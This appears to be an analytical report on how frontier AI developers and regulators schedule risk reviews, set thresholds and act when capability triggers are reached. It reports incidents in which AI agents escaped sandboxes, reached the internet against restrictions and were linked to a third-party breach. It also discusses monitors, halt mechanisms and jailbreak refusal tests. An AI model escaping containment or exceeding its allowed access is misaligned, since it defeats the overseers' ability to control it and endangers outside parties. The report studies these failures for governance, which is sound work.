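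OpenAI's agents produced such an event on 26 May, more than six weeks before the breach. An entry like this one would have given the team that noticed the event a named person to tell and a required response. However, the right entry is easy to write in hindsight, and a register doesn't help with assumptions that nobody thought to include. The most useful assumptions to look for are those that a decision to run a test or release a model depends on, such as the belief that a sandbox will hold.

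A long register would soon go out of date. Participants at the workshop worried that both risk modelling and AI evaluation lack the resources to keep up with new risks. A developer can keep the register short by varying each number in its estimate across a plausible range and seeing how much the result changes. Assumptions that barely change the result can wait. The developer should also link related entries, because Jackson and colleagues expect abilities to improve together. For example, a model that is better than expected at writing malicious software is probably also better at avoiding detection, so evidence against one assumption is a reason to check the other.

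The owner of each entry needs access to the information that would show it to be false. The workshop suggested using incident databases, reports on attackers' methods and records of how customers use a model. These often belong to different teams. If the owner cannot see the relevant records, the developer should give them access or assign the entry to someone who has it.

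## Choosing review intervals and the events that force a review

Monitoring produces evidence every day, but a rating changes only when someone reviews it. An organisation can review ratings on fixed dates, review them after particular events, or revise its estimates whenever new data arrive. These methods fail in different ways, and the main company policies and laws now combine scheduled reviews with event-triggered ones.

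### Calendar, event-driven and continuous review

A calendar review takes place at a fixed interval, such as every six months. Because it happens whether or not anyone has noticed a change, it can pick up slow trends and unreported problems. It typically fails by coming too late. If a model's abilities change at a random moment, the next review is on average half an interval away, and at worst a full one. A team may also rush the work to meet the deadline.

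An off-cycle review starts with an event instead, such as a security breach, a new tool or a jump in test scores, and can begin the same day. But somebody has to recognise the event, and some problems never produce one. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, contractors' conversations lacked these classifiers from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with them, until April 2026. Because the gap was there from the start, there was no later change to trigger a review.

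Anthropic's full review of its catastrophic risks, published in February 2026, did not close the gap either, and the classifiers stayed off until April.

With continuous updating, software recalculates a risk estimate each time data arrive. A daily automated check that sent a forbidden test request through every route to the model would probably have found the missing classifiers within a day, as long as the contractors' route was on its list. But software checks only what someone has set it up to check, and frequent checks produce false alarms. Many small revisions can also add up to a large change in a rating that nobody decided to make. Letting automatic checks trigger a review is safer than letting them change the rating.

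### What an interval costs

If an ability doubles every d months, it grows in t months by a factor of

2^(t/d)

The table below applies this to METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months and to seven months, the top of the range METR gave in January. The last column uses the invented 40-hour threshold from the earlier alert example, and is based on a 3.6-month doubling time, half a month to judge the results, and three months to build safeguards.

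| Time between tests | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth at 7 months | Alert needed for a 40-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold | 17 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold | 11 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 6 hours |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 3.3-fold | 2 hours |

An organisation that tests once a year would need an alert at a time horizon of 2 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was already more than twice that, so the alert would always be on and provide no information.

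Six months at the slower pace costs as much growth as three months at the faster one. A company that chose a six-month interval when abilities doubled every seven months would have to halve it to accept the same growth today. It is therefore better to decide how much growth is acceptable and work out the interval from that:

t = d × log2(g)

Here g is the largest acceptable growth between tests. If g is 2, the interval is one doubling time (d), or 3.6 months. If g is 1.5, the interval is about 2.1 months. The organisation can recalculate the interval whenever its estimate of d changes.

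The doubling time comes mainly from software tasks, so an organisation worried about biology should use a measure from biology if it has one, and otherwise treat 3.6 months as a rough guide.

### How Anthropic's interval went from three months to six

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required comprehensive tests at least every three months, as well as after every fourfold increase in effective compute. The three-month limit was meant to catch improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting, that use hardly any extra compute.

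A year later, Anthropic (2026) reviewed its compliance with the policy and found that it had completed its latest round of tests three days late. The delay mattered little, because at the current pace an ability grows by about 2% in three days. The company said the extra days had allowed its teams to improve their elicitation. In October 2024 it extended the interval from three months to six and kept the fourfold compute trigger. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive tests and better methods.

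The same review offers some support for this. It found that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers let a model try several times and keep the best answer. Still, the evidence is one company's account of a deadline it had just missed, and a sceptic could say that Anthropic broke a rule and then relaxed it. Anthropic could also have kept short tests every three months and allowed six months for the thorough round.

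The compute trigger may have mattered less than it seems. The current policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes log(4)/log(9) of a year, or about 7.6 months, so the six-month limit would arrive first. The compute trigger would be reached first only if effective compute grew faster.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this arrangement with Risk Reports. Anthropic now publishes one every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. Each report describes the company's models and safeguards as they stood on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic added the coverage date in July to make thorough reports easier to produce without last-minute updates.

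A report is already a month old when it appears. If the next one comes six months later, readers are by then relying on seven-month-old information, and an ability that doubles every 3.6 months has grown almost fourfold. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, remarked that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now "seems like quite a while". The six months between reports matter far more than the month before publication, so the policy also needs off-cycle analyses.

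### Which events start an off-cycle analysis

Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, names two events after which Anthropic has to publish an analysis of an individual model:

- The company publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model it has already analysed in public for risks from chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment or automated research and development. (Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.)
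- The company judges that a model in internal use could pose misalignment or automated-research risks significantly greater than those of every model it has analysed in public. It then has 30 days to publish.

Comparing a new model with everything analysed so far, instead of with its immediate predecessor, is a good choice because a run of small unanalysed improvements will eventually count as significant.

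The 30-day limit is weaker than it looks because it starts when Anthropic reaches its judgement, not when staff begin using the model, and the policy sets no deadline for that judgement. OpenAI has no such rule, but its experience in the summer of 2026 shows how much the starting date matters. Thirty days counted from 26 May, when its agents first got around their internet restrictions, would have ended on 25 June, before the Hugging Face breach. Counted from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, they would have ended on 19 August. An organisation that copies Anthropic's rule should also set a deadline for the judgement, for instance two weeks after first use of each internal model.

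The list also omits incidents, new tools and failed safeguards. Anthropic's next scheduled Risk Report must describe noteworthy departures from its stated safeguards, but the information may be months old by the time it is published.

### What the August 2026 Risk Report contained

Anthropic published its second Risk Report of the year on 14 August, with a coverage date of 15 July. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) gives the report's length as 186 pages.

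The policy requires each report to include, for each threat model, evidence on what Anthropic's models can do and how they behave, a description of the safeguards and how well they work, and an estimate of the remaining risk. Anthropic then assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. It must also review its decisions since the last report to use new models internally, and ask whether they still appear reasonable given what it has learned. This lets the company check the quicker judgements it made between reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and share it with the board.

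In the August review, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Because incidents are not on the off-cycle list, the policy did not require Anthropic to publish the higher rating before the scheduled report.

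The report also covered an unreleased model, which Anthropic called Model 2 and said it had no plans to release. According to Zvi, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. A review schedule tied only to public releases would have left Model 2 out.

Anthropic also revealed the missing biological-weapons classifiers in this report, about four months after the gap closed. The disclosure is evidence of candour, but a review that describes a failure afterwards cannot replace a daily check that the safeguard is running.

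### OpenAI's schedule and the legal minimums

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* separates reviews of the framework itself from reviews of a model. OpenAI commits to assessing the framework at least every 12 months, counted from the effective dates of the Californian and European rules. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), so the first assessment under that law is due by 1 January 2027.

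A year between reviews would be far too long for a model's rating, but it is more reasonable for the rules, which should change less often. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports that explain why the risks of its most capable models are acceptable. It also commits to updating a report sooner if something materially undermines that explanation, such as further training, a riskier use of the model or a serious incident.

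The legal texts follow a similar pattern. SB 53's updating rules apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but the European Commission has said that when it enforces the AI Act for signatories, it will focus on whether they follow the Code. On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

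| Rules | Fixed intervals | Events that require action sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | A public or internal model that goes significantly beyond those already analysed |
| OpenAI's framework | Framework assessment every 12 months; decision on updating model reports every 6 months | A material change in a model's abilities or use, or a serious incident |
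| California's SB 53 | Framework review every year; summary of risks from internal use every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | A new or substantially modified model (report by the time of release); a critical safety incident (report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk) |
| EU Code of Practice | Framework assessment every 12 months; updated report every 6 months on the most capable models | A material change in a model, its tools or its use; an incident or near miss with it or a similar model; evidence that the assessment was wrong |

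The Code has the widest list of events that force a review. It includes near misses and incidents involving similar models, so a breach at one company can oblige a competitor to review its own model. When a signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an update, it must complete the full assessment before putting the changed version on the market. For other events, it has "a reasonable amount of time".

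Under the Code, signatories also run short tests between full assessments throughout a model's life. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes these as "lighter-touch" evaluations, which software can carry out. Signatories choose when to run them and justify those trigger points in their frameworks. The triggers can be based on time, training compute, stage of development, or changes in users or tools. If the results are worrying, the signatory widens the assessment or starts the full process. This limits the work that frequent checks take and reserves more demanding work for when the evidence justifies it. However, the Code sets no maximum gap between the short tests, which is a weakness.

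OpenAI's wording is looser than the Code's in two places. The Code says that signatories "will continuously" assess risk, partly through short tests, whereas OpenAI says that it "may from time to time" run them. The Code also waives the six-month update if a model's capabilities, tendencies, tools and access are all unchanged. OpenAI's version of this exception depends only on whether capabilities have "materially" changed. A model with new tools but the same underlying abilities could therefore miss its six-month update, unless OpenAI's separate rule on riskier uses applied.

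Both texts also waive the update when the developer expects to release a more capable model within a month. This avoids wasted work, since the new model needs its own report. But if the release is delayed, the old model's report becomes more out of date, so an organisation that adopts this exception should make it expire on the planned release date.

SB 53 is less demanding about events. A developer's framework must describe any criteria that trigger an update, but the developer chooses them. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody may not qualify. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen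 the law in August, after the Hugging Face breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California may widen its incident reporting requirements. In September, the governor asked agencies for recommendations on this and other subjects by 16 November. On 17 November, Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, still counted SB 53 as the only one of the state's new AI safety laws with binding duties for developers. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

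The light touch is partly deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, because rules written too early could lock in ineffective policies. Laws also change slowly. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. An ability that doubles every 3.6 months grows about a hundredfold in that time. Organisations should treat the legal intervals as minimum requirements and set their own according to how fast capabilities are changing.

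### A layered schedule

The schedule below is an inference from these rules and from Anthropic's experience. No company has tested it as a whole, and the intervals assume that AI abilities keep doubling about every 3.6 months.

| Layer | When | Owner | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Every day | Head of safeguards | A log confirming that each safeguard ran on every route to the model, with an alert if one did not |
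| Short capability tests | Every month, at set points in training, and before a model gets new tools or permissions | Head of model evaluation | One page comparing scores with predictions, and a decision on whether to start a fuller review |
| Off-cycle review | Finished within two weeks of a listed event | Risk officer | A written decision to keep or change the rating |
| Full review | At least every six months, and before the release of a significantly more capable model | Risk officer, with the chief executive's approval | A report on every model in use, including internal ones |
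| Review of the rules | Every year, or sooner if another review shows that they have stopped working | Board committee | A revised framework with a list of changes |

The monthly tests make a full review every six months tolerable because they keep the gap between measurements at one month, so the alert in the earlier example can stay at 17 hours instead of dropping to 6. However, they cover only the dangers that somebody has written a test for. The full review has to look for the others, and for those an organisation still accepts roughly threefold growth between reviews. An organisation with enough staff to do a good full review every three months should do so.

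The Code's list of events is a good starting point for off-cycle reviews. An organisation should add safeguard failures, assumptions behind the rating that no longer hold, and large changes in price or number of users. It should count the two weeks from the day anyone first records the event, so that they include any time spent judging its importance.

An off-cycle review should not postpone the next full review. Otherwise a busy company could go from one narrow review to the next and never look at all its models together. If several events happen in the same fortnight, the risk officer can cover them in one review, as long as it meets the earliest deadline.

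The risk officer should have no responsibility for research or products. The Code recommends the same separation for the executive who supports and monitors risk management. It assigns ownership of the risks to the executives who run research and products, because their decisions create those risks. In a small organisation, one person may own several layers, but someone else should approve the full review.

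### When frequent review becomes a formality

Critics of frequent review can argue that people stop thinking when they repeat the same exercise, and simply copy the previous report, change the date and approve it. Anthropic's account of its three-month tests gives this objection some support. Frequent reviews also take time. If a full review takes a team six weeks, four a year would take 24 weeks, almost half the team's time, and leave less for improving the tests.

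Frequent reviews are also less likely to find anything. If changes that matter arrive independently, on average once a year, the chance that at least one has occurred since the last review is

1 − e^(−t)

where t is the interval in years. That gives 63% for a yearly review, 22% for a quarterly one and 8% for a monthly one. People who review a rating every month would find nothing new eleven times out of twelve, and could easily miss the exception.

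This is a strong argument against asking people to repeat a full review every month. It is a much weaker argument against short automated tests, because boredom does not affect software. It also does not justify waiting a year, since a yearly review finds more only because more has gone wrong in the meantime.

Organisations can also make it harder for reviewers to repeat the last assessment without thinking. The Code lets signatories reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so reviewers can spend their time on what has changed. They can start with the assumptions behind the current rating and try to show that one of them is false. Recording predictions before each test also helps, because a wrong prediction makes it harder to copy the previous conclusions.

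A thorough review may leave a rating unchanged because the old rating was right. But if several reviews in a row change no rating, safeguard or test while the models keep improving, the organisation should assume that its reviewers are missing something and have someone from outside the team repeat the latest review.

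## Deciding and acting when a trigger point is reached

After reviewers judge a model's risk, someone has to decide whether to restrict the model, release it or stop training it. At the leading developers, different people usually test a model and approve its release, but both groups work for the company that wants to sell it.

### Who decides

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff first run automated tests on each covered model. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group reads the results and can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. The group also judges whether the planned safeguards are sufficient and recommends what to do. The chief executive,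 or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision.

The chief executive has a lot of control over the advisory group. Leadership appoints its members for a year at a time, appoints its chair, and can decide without its participation, so the group cannot "filibuster". Deciding without the group helps when the company has to restrict a model quickly, but it also means that the chief executive could release a model without waiting for the group's advice. An organisation that copies the structure could allow decisions without the group only when they tighten restrictions. Any one of several people could then impose a temporary restriction, which could be lifted only through the full process.

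Anthropic requires both its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer to approve each Risk Report, so in principle either can hold one up. In the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, a governance body such as the company's AGI Safety Council approves the plan for responding to an alert.

None of these arrangements gives anyone outside the company a vote. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes a US House bill that would let the secretary of homeland security order a dangerous system slowed or shut down. A rival Senate bill would leave that decision to the companies. California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped test environments, and wants a judge to order safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

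### Why unclear evidence needs a default

An advisory group may have good reasons to ask for a deep dive, but training and internal use can continue during the study. The delay does little harm if the model is waiting for release, because OpenAI has to finish its assessment before releasing it. If staff are already using the model, though, they keep using it under the old safeguards until somebody changes them.

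When evidence is ambiguous about whether a model has crossed a threshold, the response depends on the burden of proof. A company that must rule out a crossing has to tighten its safeguards, while one that must act only on proof of a crossing can leave them unchanged.

When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's framework by default requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. If the company only forecasts that a model will reach Critical, the framework requires additional safeguards during development but does not mention a halt.

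### When precaution is worth its cost

Let C be the loss from restricting a model needlessly, M the loss from failing to restrict a model that has crossed the threshold, and p the probability that the model has crossed it.

If the organisation restricts the model, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C, because it wastes the restriction only if the model has not crossed. If it leaves the model alone, its expected cost is p × M. Restricting is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

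p > C / (C + M)

| Cost of a missed crossing | Restrict when the probability of a crossing exceeds |
|---|---|
| Same as needless precaution | 50% |
| 5 times as much | 17% |
| 20 times as much | 4.8% |
| 100 times as much | 1% |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.1% |

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, less than a third of the invented 40-hour threshold used earlier, but the confidence interval reached 66 hours. If the uncertainty above 12 hours follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true figure had roughly an 8% chance of being over 40. An organisation that considers a missed crossing 20 times as bad as needless precaution should therefore act, even though its best estimate is far below the threshold.

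The formula assumes that the precaution works. If the safeguards would prevent only half of the harm, M has to be halved, and the bar rises from 4.8% to about 9%. The half that would still occur is a reason to look for better safeguards.

### What the rule leaves out

Irreversible harm, such as an epidemic or the theft of a model's weights, is hard to express as a value of M, and setting M very high doesn't solve the problem. If M is 100,000 times C, the rule recommends precaution at a probability of 0.001%. No existing test can show that the probability is lower than that, so the rule would recommend precaution whatever the tests found. For such harms, an organisation is better off with a fixed requirement that safeguards come first.

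The rule also counts all costs equally, no matter who bears them. A developer bears the cost of a delay itself, but the victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic are mostly other people. Suppose M is 20 times C, but the developer would bear only 5% of M. The two costs would then be equal for the developer, so it would wait until a crossing was 50% likely, about ten times the probability at which acting makes sense for society as a whole. Legal liability can narrow this gap.

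C includes more than lost revenue. Restricting a model that finds software flaws also affects people who would use it to fix them. Anthropic has argued more broadly that the world may be less safe if one developer pauses while less careful rivals continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic gave this reason in February 2026 when it withdrew its commitment to pause. The argument could be right, but it is hard to test, and a developer could use it to make C as large as it liked.

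Small risks also add up across decisions. If an organisation leaves ten models unrestricted, and each has an independent 4% chance of having crossed its trigger point, there is about a one in three chance that at least one has.

An organisation should settle C and M before it has a particular model to argue about, when nobody yet knows which answer will suit them. Then it only has to estimate p when the test results arrive.

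### Raising a rating without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which combined stronger security for the model's weights with measures meant to keep it from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for such help, but it could no longer rule that out as it had for earlier models. It described its decision to apply the safeguards as precautionary and provisional.

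OpenAI did something similar in biology. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company set out plans in June 2025 for stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security as its models approached the High threshold. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in biology, although it lacked definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

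Precaution imposed a fairly small burden in both cases, because it kept neither model off the market. A higher rating doesn't guarantee that the safeguards are in place everywhere. Anthropic left the contractors' conversations without biological-weapons classifiers from May 2025 until April 2026.

Anthropic had more difficulty with its threshold for AI research, which a model would reach if it could fully automate the work of a junior remote researcher at the company. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that the model had reached this threshold. It decided to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, without first settling whether the model had crossed the threshold. These reports assess the risk that a model will act on its own to undermine its developer's work or systems. The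 first under this commitment, for Claude Opus 4.6, came out in February 2026.

This meant Anthropic didn't have to keep arguing about a vague threshold. But writing a report doesn't restrict a model, so this precaution only helps if someone is prepared to hold the model back because of its findings.

### How OpenAI handled Astra

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It published a notice the next day. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests.

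OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay, according to an official who spoke to Axios. Axios said this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks.

By 18 August, OpenAI had completed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold while the company used smaller runs to check how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Many Astra workloads also waited for staff to move them to more secure environments, starting with safety research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety. However, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company had suspended staff access to a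 model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. It rated Astra Critical on 1 September. It had already been treating the model as possibly Critical for more than three weeks, so precautions were in force before the formal rating.

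A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI published several results in support of the rating:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it also ran its newer test on Chrome's V8 engine.
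- During the newer test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had asked it to find and that the software's maintainers did not know about.
- In a trial led by experts, it built an attack on a well-protected browser that took effect when the browser opened a file. The attack escaped the browser's own sandbox and ran commands on the computer.
- It combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

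These abilities are serious, but one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems. OpenAI could have argued that Astra did not meet the definition and asked for more tests. Instead, it chose the higher rating, in line with the precaution rule.

OpenAI then had to decide which safeguards were enough. The Preparedness Framework describes detailed safeguards for High models but not for Critical ones. OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level, but was still rewriting it in mid-August. The company therefore worked out the requirements for Critical models when Astra was already finished and waiting, and then judged that it met them.

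The release conditions addressed the risks of people misusing Astra and of Astra acting without permission. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, and defenders in the Daybreak Blue programme would get access later. Accounts that OpenAI considered higher-risk got a version that refused more requests. Monitors would check the model's reasoning and actions for all users and stop activity that looked unauthorised.

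In a test that used known tricks for getting past a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's failure rate was 8.5%, about a fifth of Sol's 41%. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would still have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, so the other layers matter.

OpenAI also placed tempting targets around very hard tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to reach the targets in 56% of tests that simulated the original benchmark, while Astra never tried. Astra's result is encouraging, but the model may have recognised the targets as bait, and the tests cannot rule out rare failures.

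Astra launched on 3 September, 27 days after the notice. At the pace METR measures, that is about a quarter of the time AI agents take to double the length of task they can complete.

### The September pause and the halt mechanism

On 20 September, an internal research model that should have had no internet access found a gap in its sandbox's network filtering and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to Stan, an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until staff shut it down about two and a half hours after the alert.

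OpenAI responded by pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's conditions for resuming were validating its fixes and completing more adversarial testing. It abandoned training of the model involved and planned a new run with more alignment work. The pause ended on 1 October. Three weeks later, KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that two outside evaluators had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

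OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping models in its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if Control Room itself fails.

The 35 seconds start when a person or automated software decides to stop the job. A faster switch would not shorten the 12 minutes before the alert. If the automatic stop had worked within 35 seconds on 20 September, the agent would have had access for about 13 minutes instead of 2 hours and 42 minutes.

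An organisation should also practise using its halt mechanism. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority to concentrate on continuous adversarial testing. A drill might have shown that the automatic stop did not work. Drills should cover released models too, since stopping those is harder. Stan cites experts who point out that large models run across many data centres designed to keep working when one part fails, and that a developer may not control all of those data centres.

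### Safety cases and reviews between stages

During the September pause, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases in AI training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

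A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For a training run, the broad claim might be that agents cannot do serious harm outside their environment. It could rest on the claims that the network blocks outside access, that monitors quickly notice any attempt to get out, and that an alert automatically stops the run. The events of 20 September would have counted against the claims about the network and the automatic stop, but supported the claim about the monitors.

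Requiring a safety case also means that a run can continue only after somebody has made a convincing argument that it is safe. Otherwise, the default is to continue until somebody finds a reason to stop. OpenAI treats full safety cases as "an aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings complex behaviour that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The benefit also depends on who has to be convinced, because a safety case that the research team both writes and approves may only record the team's existing opinion.

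By November, OpenAI had put reviews between three stages: research, use by staff and public release. EconoTimes describes each stage. During research, models train without live internet access while teams of other models try to break out of the same kind of environment. Before staff can use a model more widely, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can catch unsafe actions. Staff then use it with access to the internet and company systems. Before release, the company runs further tests and examines the alerts from internal use.

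Each stage provides evidence for the next, and the company must complete each review before taking a step it wants to take. OpenAI held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when they needed more time to meet its standards. The reviews would have done little about the Hugging Face breach because it happened during research. Containment and monitoring therefore have to work from the start of training.

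### How much the trigger points achieved

OpenAI did slow down. It held back its largest training run and gave up two weeks of other training in the summer and 11 days in the autumn. It says the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Holding back Astra probably also delayed a lot of revenue. A week after the launch, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for the model had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

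It is harder to tell how much of this the capability threshold caused. The Hugging Face breach and the first signs of Critical capability came within weeks of each other, and OpenAI cited both in explaining the slowdown. The breach might have forced a pause even without a Critical threshold. The threshold's effect is clearest in the measures specific to Astra, such as monitoring all tool-enabled use of the model and limiting access to its advanced security skills at launch.

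A sceptic can also point out that OpenAI ran most of the tests, interpreted them, wrote the requirements for a Critical model, decided that Astra met them, and chose when to restart training. The new controls it described in August were supposed to stop a single compromised workload from reaching the internet by itself. On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a configuration error let a model reach the internet. OpenAI had been too confident in at least one of its controls. But its monitors detected the new escape in about 12 minutes, whereas in July the company took more than a week to realise that its agents had breached Hugging Face.

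Anthropic also judged its own evidence, but reached a different conclusion. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes its guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause. The Next Web adds that the company cited its 186-page Risk Report in support. Both companies may have been right about their own models, but neither had to convince any outsiders before continuing training.

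The trigger points changed what OpenAI did for several weeks under leaders who were willing to act on them. Nobody yet knows whether they would have the same effect under a chief executive who disagreed. An organisation can make its trigger points less dependent on goodwill by writing the conditions for restarting before it needs a pause, when nobody is waiting to resume work. After a sandbox breach, these conditions could include finding the cause, passing a new escape test and showing that the automatic stop works. Someone who does not report to the head of research should then confirm in writing that the organisation has met each condition.

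## Changing the thresholds themselves

Developers write most capability thresholds before any model has the ability in question, so some turn out to be wrong. A threshold may cover an ability that proves fairly harmless, or use wording so vague that nobody can tell whether a model has reached it. A company therefore must be able to revise its thresholds, which is a form of double-loop learning. But revision is also the easiest way to avoid an unwelcome obligation, because changing a definition takes little time and almost no money, while new safeguards take months to build and holding back a model loses revenue.

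Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed their thresholds. Anthropic's changes are easier to follow because it keeps old versions of its policy online and logs its reasons for most changes.

### Anthropic's revisions before 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required stronger safeguards for any model that reached a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation. This is roughly the ability to copy itself, obtain resources and keep running without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint". When a model reaches it, the company runs more tests and speeds up its preparations, but the stronger safeguards are no longer automatic. Anthropic said it had wanted "some threshold" in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it now thought the ability, at the level first described, was too modest to need those safeguards.

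That loosened the policy, though for a believable reason. The same revision added a new threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Instead, the company had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from every threshold. In principle this is stricter, since passing a listed test is no longer enough. But outsiders can't show that the company broke its rule by comparing a published score with a published limit.

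In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two levels, each with its own required safeguards. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities. In the same update, the company dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic argued that thresholds don't naturally fall into levels. That is fair, but it was the old promise that made the company prepare early.

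Six weeks later, in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who steals a model. The company reasoned that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that these people were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats all of a model's refusals, than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but the timing is awkward because Anthropic first released a model under that standard the same month.

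### The 2026 rewrite

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic was still struggling to rule out that its models had crossed the lower research threshold, and it conceded that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". If a model crossed that threshold, the policy required the company to identify the most pressing risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole policy. The new version has no threshold at the level of an entry-level researcher, and its research threshold begins where models could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

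Anthropic still has the main duty attached to the old threshold, because its regular Risk Reports must analyse misalignment. But it removed the threshold when it could no longer confidently say that its models were below it.

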